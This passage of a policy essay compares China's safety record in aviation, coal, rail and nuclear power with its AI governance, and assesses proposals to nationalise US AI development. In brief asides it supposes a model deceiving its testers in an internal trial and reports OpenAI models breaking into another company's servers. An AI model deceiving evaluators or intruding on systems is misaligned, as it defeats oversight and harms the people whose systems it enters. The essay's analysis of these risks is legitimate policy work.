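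Ding and Li start from these unexpected successes and look for what produced them, partly through interviews. They credit international industry associations. A crash makes passengers nervous about flying in general, so every airline has a reason to help the weakest ones improve. Nuclear operators have a similar incentive, and they formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators after Chernobyl. Members share incidents and performance data in private, where their peers can put pressure on the laggards. Ding argues that a poorly run plant will submit honest data to its peers but not to the public, and that private shaming therefore works better than public shaming in these industries. The secrecy also makes the theory hard to check, and a study that begins with successes can't easily show whether the same associations failed elsewhere.

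The history of Chinese aviation suggests that foreign help was not enough to make flying safe. In *China's Air Safety Overhaul*, Fuller describes how Boeing, Airbus and the FAA began advising and training Chinese airlines and regulators in the mid-1990s, but crash rates stayed high. In 2002 China's leadership put Yang Yuanyuan in charge of the aviation regulator, the CAAC, held him accountable for safety targets and let him shut down airlines or fire regulators. Yang gave foreign investigators access to crash sites and allowed the International Air Transport Association to audit Chinese airlines and publish the results. By the late 2000s, Chinese airlines had lower fatal-accident rates than airlines in Europe and the United States.

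Yang also slowed the industry down, which suggests that Chinese officials don't always put growth first. According to AeroSafety World's *President's Message* (2007), traffic grew 19.5% in the first half of that year, and Yang said that staff and facilities couldn't support that growth. He limited it and toughened the requirements for becoming a captain.

The state similarly restrained the nuclear industry. Before the Fukushima accident in Japan, there was talk of raising China's 2020 target for nuclear capacity from 40 gigawatts to 70, 86 or even 100. On 16 March 2011, five days after the accident began, the State Council suspended approvals of new plants until new safety rules were in place (Carnegie Endowment, 2011). So the state can stop an industry quickly once its leaders are frightened. In this case, the accident that frightened them happened in another country and was visible to the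 whole world.

### Reporting faults under threat of punishment

Airlines need pilots to report mistakes that didn't cause a crash, because the next mistake might. The American system encourages this by protecting people who report. Connell (2016), of NASA, described it at a seminar in Tianjin as confidential, voluntary and non-punitive. Ding found that staff in China feared being punished for reporting a fault, and that the authorities overcame this fear by punishing people more for staying silent.

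Since 1997 the CAAC has required Chinese airliners to carry quick access recorders, which log flight data that airlines can easily download. Many airlines used the data to fine, suspend and publicly name pilots. *Fairly Disciplined* (Rosenkrans, 2009) reports that pilots at Shanghai Airlines responded by saying as little as possible. Captains there also stopped letting first officers fly, because a junior pilot's mistake would get both of them punished.

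In 2005 the airline began a trial of what it called a conditional non-punitive programme. It went easier on pilots who reported a mistake within 48 hours, provided the recorder confirmed their account and they had not made a related mistake in the past year. For hard landings, which the recorder measures in multiples of gravity (g), the rules were roughly these:

| Force on landing | If the crew reports within 48 hours | If the crew stays silent |
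|---|---|---|
| 1.4 g | No action beyond tracking trends | Loses this protection |
| 1.6 g | Counselling; middle managers don't learn the names | Middle managers learn the names |
| 1.8 g | Discipline, without naming the crew to other pilots | Other pilots may learn the names |
| 2.0 g | Suspension, retraining, a possible fine and naming | The same |

Pilots filed 4 reports in 2004, 262 in 2005, 540 in 2006 and 716 in 2007. The rate of actual violations didn't rise. Many of the reports concerned landings that turned out to be within limits, but that is a minor drawback compared with the benefit of getting pilots to talk.

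Ding's summary therefore covers only half of what happened at Shanghai. The airline punished pilots who kept silent, but it also reduced the penalties for pilots who were honest. The threat was credible only because the flight recorder would expose a pilot who said nothing. China's AI rules also rely on developers reporting problems to the government, but regulators have no comparable record of what happens inside a developer's offices. If a model deceives its testers during an internal trial and the staff keep quiet, the state may never find out.

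Fear hasn't disappeared from aviation either. In its 2021 paper, the CAAC listed "no-punishment" among the problems it wanted to fix. It also reported that in the north-east, where it was introducing scores for staff discipline, incidents caused by human error fell month by month from September 2020 and reached zero in December. Staff may have been working more safely, or they may have learned not to report incidents. AirlineRatings' *China seeks airline whistleblowers to highlight safety breaches* reports that after a fatal crash in 2022, the regulator urged frontline workers to "dare to be" whistleblowers, which suggests it thought some were afraid to speak up. The evidence since then is more encouraging for at least one carrier, Xiamen Airlines, which received 21,365 voluntary reports in 2024, according to IATA's *Safety Leadership in Practice*.

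### Coal, rail and the reliability of the figures

Coal mining became far safer, although it faced much less foreign pressure than aviation did. Officially recorded deaths fell from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to under 300 in 2020, while output more than doubled. State policy was central to how quickly deaths fell after 2003. Beijing closed thousands of small mines and shifted production to larger, better-equipped ones. Mines in other countries also became safer as they mechanised, so some of the improvement would probably have come anyway, but more slowly.

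From 2004 the central government set each province a yearly ceiling for accidental deaths, and officials who exceeded it hurt their chances of promotion. Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang's *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017) found that reported deaths bunched just below the ceilings. It also found that reported deaths fell more in provinces that passed the incentive down to city officials, though that finding depends on the same reported figures. The policy probably saved lives and also led some officials to falsify their numbers. At least part of the decline in reported deaths is probably real, since hiding thousands of dead miners every year would be much harder than hiding a few near the limit.

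In high-speed rail, by contrast, the state was in command and speed took priority over safety. On 23 July 2011 a train hit another that had stopped on a viaduct near Wenzhou, in eastern China, killing 40 people. Tu and Livingston, writing days later, reported that a railway official blamed badly designed signalling and undertrained staff. They also reported that earlier, on another line, a German expert had wanted drivers of China's first 350 km/h trains to train for two to three months, but the drivers were ordered to finish in 10 days. At Wenzhou, the authorities buried wreckage and reopened the line before the investigation was complete. Users of the microblogging site Weibo spread the news and provoked national outrage.

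The Ministry of Railways both ran the trains and regulated them, so it had a reason to play down its own failures. Yang didn't have that incentive because he didn't run a transport service. Drexel and Kelley say that after Wenzhou the government made a show of reform that had little effect on safety. That seems too harsh for the railways, since the government abolished the ministry in 2013 and separated operation from regulation, and the high-speed network had no crash of that size in the decade after Wenzhou.

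Aviation's death totals are probably more trustworthy than coal's, because a missing airliner is hard to hide from passengers' families and the foreign companies that built it. The causes of crashes are easier to hide. In March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737 hit a mountain, killing all 132 people aboard and ending the long run without deaths. In May 2026 American investigators released flight data showing that someone had probably cut off the fuel to both engines deliberately and that there may have been a struggle in the cockpit, according to an Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal. China still hadn't published its final report, although international standards call for investigators to aim to publish within about a year. It had refused a request for information on national security grounds, according to AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security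 Concerns*.

China is not unusual in failing to publish a crash report. *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say* (Lampert, 2026) reports that only about half of accidents investigated under international rules get a published final report. But China's use of national security to justify withholding information about a passenger flight is a bad sign for disclosure of AI accidents, because Chinese leaders regard AI as far more sensitive. Airlines elsewhere may also miss a lesson about pilots' mental health that could save lives.

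### Whether AI resembles aviation

Ding and Li's mechanism depends on companies suffering for each other's accidents. AI companies do to some extent, because a serious disaster could bring tighter rules for all of them. But a rival's failure can also be an opportunity for an AI company, whereas an airline would gain little by telling nervous passengers that crashes are a foreign problem. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers in July 2026, the commentary on *Qiushi*'s website blamed America's market-led approach.

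Companies also need to agree on what counts as failure. Shanghai Airlines could tell a 1.6 g landing from a 1.8 g one, but AI testers disagree about what to measure and how to score it. Ding says preventive work is difficult partly because nobody has a concrete picture of an AI accident. Ding also notes that in other industries, severe loss of life has usually prompted new safety institutions. A commentary from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that countries now compete over how to define AI risk. If so, a country may suspect that even a technically sound measure from a rival is meant to slow it down.

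Firms could in principle share information about AI risks confidentially. In 2023 four American companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, which shares such information among its members. To take part, a Chinese developer would have to tell foreign competitors about faults in its best models. Chinese authorities reportedly screen DeepSeek's investors and worry about its staff travelling, so they would be unlikely to welcome that. CnAISDA, a coalition of Chinese research institutions, represents the country abroad and advises the government, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It could help governments and scientists talk, but it isn't a forum for developers to share information about faults in their models.

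The last condition, foreign associations willing to admit Chinese members, looks the hardest to meet. Boeing and Airbus helped Chinese airlines because they wanted to sell them aircraft, and the FAA could keep unsafe Chinese carriers out of American airports. American AI companies are competing with Chinese developers, and anyone abroad can download an open-weight model without a regulator's approval. Drexel and Kelley recommend restricting the flow of some AI research to China, which might delay dangerous capabilities but would also make the kind of help that worked in aviation less likely.

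AI therefore meets these conditions poorly at present. Coal mining shows that the state can sometimes prevent accidents without them, but mine inspectors could count dead miners and close the mines where they died. AI inspectors would need to recognise a dangerous model before it had killed anyone.

### Who would notice a hidden problem?

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang doubts that top Chinese officials would notice harm from AI before it was too late to reverse. The government makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them, buys from them and regulates them, so strict regulation would hurt its own interests. Zhang also calls China's political system tightly coupled, meaning that its parts depend on one another so closely that a mistake spreads before anyone can interrupt it. When the leadership calls for a "whole of society" push for AI, agencies, companies and local governments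 move together, without necessarily taking precautions.

The rush by local governments to adopt DeepSeek's R1 is the sort of behaviour Zhang has in mind. Aviation is a counterexample, since the Chinese state owned and regulated the major airlines and still made flying safer, though crashes in the 1990s had made the danger impossible to ignore. Zhang thinks the government has less incentive to act on AI because its safety risks are still speculative and pose no immediate threat to political stability.

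Critics outside the government could raise the alarm earlier, but they have little room to organise. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) says that Xi's government has crushed independent organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. The law professor Lao Dongyan criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and later criticised a proposed national internet identity system. The authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended the account. In a KPMG survey, 69% of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, but Wang warns against taking such enthusiasm at face value because the government suppresses criticism.

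The censorship is selective. People can complain about scams and job losses, and a court has ruled it unlawful for a company to dismiss a worker because AI had taken over the job. Chinese scientists also publish fairly freely about loss of control. Ding's work suggests that safety can improve without public scrutiny, because aviation and nuclear power became safer through closed meetings that deliberately excluded the press and campaigners. But those industries had recorders, inspectors and foreign peers to find problems the public couldn't see. Chinese AI has few such substitutes for public scrutiny, and an employee who saw a developer ignore a failed safety test would have no independent union, digital rights group or public-interest lawyer to turn to.

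## What does China's case show about nationalising AI in the United States?

Americans who want their government to take over AI development usually cite China as a rival and rarely as an example of how a state uses its power over developers.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government-led AI project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the United States will have some kind of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. He expects superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability, to follow. Aschenbrenner doesn't think this requires literal nationalisation, and compares the arrangement to the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The leading laboratories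 would "voluntarily" merge, leaving a single developer under state direction. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

Much of the urgency in Aschenbrenner's argument comes from China. He thinks private companies can't stop Chinese spies from stealing their methods and finished models. In another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he adds that in a decade China built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, so it could outbuild America on data centres. He also argues that competition with China affects safety, because a country with a two-year lead could stop for six months to check that its systems were under control, while one with a two-month lead would be too frightened to stop. He allows that the Chinese Communist Party might decide AI threatens it and impose "stifling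 regulation", but says he wouldn't count on it. If the party did impose such regulation, the United States would need a smaller lead and have less reason to hurry.

Others made similar arguments. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that all the leading American AI labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated".

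In 2026 the debate turned to who should own AI and the wealth it creates. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% public stake in the major AI companies, and President Trump said he and Sanders weren't that far apart on economics, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against nationalisation, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, told other executives that supporters of nationalising the laboratories had the momentum, according to Fortune (2026).

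Some proposals go further than a government stake. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies if they failed financially. Their essay mentions China only as a source of free models a few months behind the best. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants to seize the companies without paying for them, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over industry.

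### Would a Chinese lead be worse?

The security proposals assume that it would. Oscar Delaney (2025) examines this assumption in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* and ends up agreeing with it. On safety, Delaney argues that fewer people in China deeply understand the risk of an AI takeover, and that a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both countries racing recklessly. The United States, by contrast, might get far enough ahead to slow down, though Delaney isn't sure that it would.

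Several people who replied were unconvinced. Wei Dai was torn and "may actually slightly prefer" a future dominated by the Chinese Communist Party, partly because belief in eternal divine punishment is more common in the West. Dai thinks both futures are incredibly risky, however. David Althaus answered with a survey in which 16% to 19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed making some people suffer forever, compared with 10% to 14% of Americans. Joseph Chu cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had met a Politburo member who took the risk of AI takeover very seriously. That fits the official statements, but one conversation doesn't show that the state would act.

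In the reply most relevant to nationalisation, a commenter called Arepo argued that raising global tensions to stop the Chinese government from winning could do more harm than good, even if that government is worse for people's welfare than most democracies. Delaney conceded a similar point, that democratising China might be desirable but not worth the geopolitical harm. So someone can prefer an American lead and still oppose a crash programme to secure it.

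### Can a government stop dangerous work?

A company that pauses may lose customers to a competitor, while a government can accept that loss and order every company to stop. China showed that a state can do this quickly when it halted Ant Group's stock market listing and, after Fukushima, new nuclear plants. But there is no public record of it stopping a dangerous frontier model, so the evidence is much stronger for the state's power than for its willingness to use it for AI safety.

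The American government could also order private laboratories to stop, though they might fight the order in court. Ownership would remove most of that obstacle, but it could also make officials less willing to give the order. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging the laboratories, points out that if the government sets up a project to beat China, slowing it down could become politically harder, even if its lead is larger.

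Aschenbrenner imagines officials facing unclear safety test results that point to a three-month delay in the next training run, while intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He isn't confident that a government project would handle this competently, only that startups would do worse. His safety case therefore depends on the quality of whoever is in charge.

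In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that officials would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. When its scientists worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. A government project can therefore adopt a very strict limit. But the calculations put the risk below Compton's limit and the test went ahead, so we don't know whether the government would have stopped if the risk had been above it.

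Aschenbrenner objects to leaving a weapon as powerful as superintelligence to "random CEOs". Gibbons also worries about company heads making such decisions alone, but notes that an American president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. A government project could therefore move the decision from a CEO to the president, unless Congress wrote a different rule.

### Would one project end the race?

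A single American project would have no domestic competitors, and so less reason to skip safety work. China's case provides little evidence about this effect, because its developers still compete with one another. If anything, it shows that a government can steer an industry for years without ending competition within it.

Delaney says that if China takes the lead, its developers have "probably been centralized under state control", which could reduce racing between them and leave more room for safety work. This is a guess about a future China, and Delaney thinks the effect would be relatively weak and that centralisation creates other problems.

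Forethought gives reasons the effect might be small. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could slow competing companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because companies examine one another's models and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. A merger would remove those incentives along with the harmful ones.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its chips, it might move faster, build a longer lead and have more time to pause later. But a large project might be bureaucratic and less inventive. China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, or by trying to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm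 than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to sabotage the project the commission proposes rather than "sit idle" while the United States pursues permanent dominance. They describe the project as a compound in the desert, visible by satellite, where the government gathers AI chips and top researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese nationals. China could plant insiders, quietly corrupt a training run, attack the power supply or, in an extreme case, strike the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer both countries to recognise that each can disable the other's project, so that neither tries for a monopoly.

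The danger comes from a project's stated goal of dominance rather than from government ownership, since private data centres are vulnerable to the same attacks. A government that merged its country's laboratories to pursue dominance would probably replace the race between them with a more dangerous race against other countries.

### Would bad news reach the top?

Chinese officials hid the early spread of COVID-19, and Chinese aviation staff feared punishment for reporting faults. In a reply to Tomás B.'s post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025), Erich Grunewald argued that censorship and state control of the media would make the world less likely to learn of reckless decisions or early warnings in Chinese AI. The United States has a free press, courts, voters and independent organisations that could expose such problems or press the government to act on them.

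Grunewald acknowledged the Manhattan Project as an obvious counterexample but thought it too old to count for much. It is still highly relevant to a proposal modelled on it. Aschenbrenner notes that neither Congress nor even the vice president knew about the project. He wants to avoid repeating that and suggests that the Senate should confirm key officials.

The rest of his plan would make the work much more secret. Researchers would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, and would work in rooms built for handling classified information. Chinese authorities reportedly guard DeepSeek in a similar way. Both countries' measures are meant to keep secrets from getting out, but they would also make it harder for an employee to warn outsiders about a danger.

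Today's private laboratories are secretive too. Ackerman complains that most people can't see inside them and can't tell whether they are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud. But their employees can quit and speak. On leaving Anthropic in 2026, Jacob Coxon publicly accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher still at Anthropic, responded by putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Staff on a classified project could make similarly general claims, but would risk prosecution if they supported them with secret test results.

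Forethought adds that a merger would leave fewer outsiders with the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice. A rival laboratory can now test a competitor's model and announce what it finds, but after a merger no other Western company could do so. This part of China's experience therefore applies fairly well to a secret American project, but poorly to the public agencies that Schneier and Sanders propose, which would have open models and oversight by Congress.

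### Whose politics would "safe" include?

When a government defines safety, it can include its own political interests. China's filing tests, with their questions about subversion, do this plainly.

Opponents of nationalisation expect it to bring political control of AI to the United States too. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* argues that officials who co-owned AI systems would have to decide "which applications are socially acceptable". Supporters partly agree, but see this influence as an advantage. Schneier and Sanders want public AI to reflect democratic values and to be developed without the goal of replacing humans with AGI. Their aims are much more attractive than censorship, but a later government could replace them with its own.

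The clearest American evidence comes from a dispute over privately owned AI. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a Friday deadline to grant the Pentagon unrestricted access to its technology. If it refused, he could label it a "supply-chain risk", which would force military contractors to cut ties with it, according to Fortune (2026). He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic give up its limits on how people could use its Claude models, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026).

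Beijing makes companies add restrictions, while the Pentagon wanted one to remove them, but in both cases the state put its own priorities above the developer's judgment of what was safe. American courts and the constitutional protection of speech make it harder for Washington to impose a political line on a private company's chatbot. They would give much less protection against what the government built into its own model, so nationalisation would make the United States more like China in this respect.

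### How far the comparison goes

China's leading AI developers are mostly private companies, so their conduct is decent evidence about state direction but weak evidence about government ownership. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has been relatively open about frontier risk, which is mildly encouraging for supporters of public ownership, but the laboratory doesn't build the strongest models and so faces less temptation to cut corners on safety.

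By the end of 2026 the United States had itself moved some way toward state direction. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic without owning any of it. Export controls also give the government power over private laboratories, because a company with customers around the world would find it hard to launch a model that it couldn't legally offer abroad. Access to models before their release gives the government further power. China's case is therefore more useful to Americans as evidence about powers their government already has than about nationalisation.

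This weakens the safety case for nationalisation, because a government that wanted more testing or a delay could demand either without buying or seizing a company. Ownership would do more to increase secrecy and the government's control over what the models are used for. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has nevertheless said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

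Government control would not by itself make an American AGI project safe. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven features to reduce the risks of a project under direct US government control. China's Ministry of Railways, which both ran and regulated the trains, is a good reason to keep the inspectors outside the project and give them the authority to stop it.
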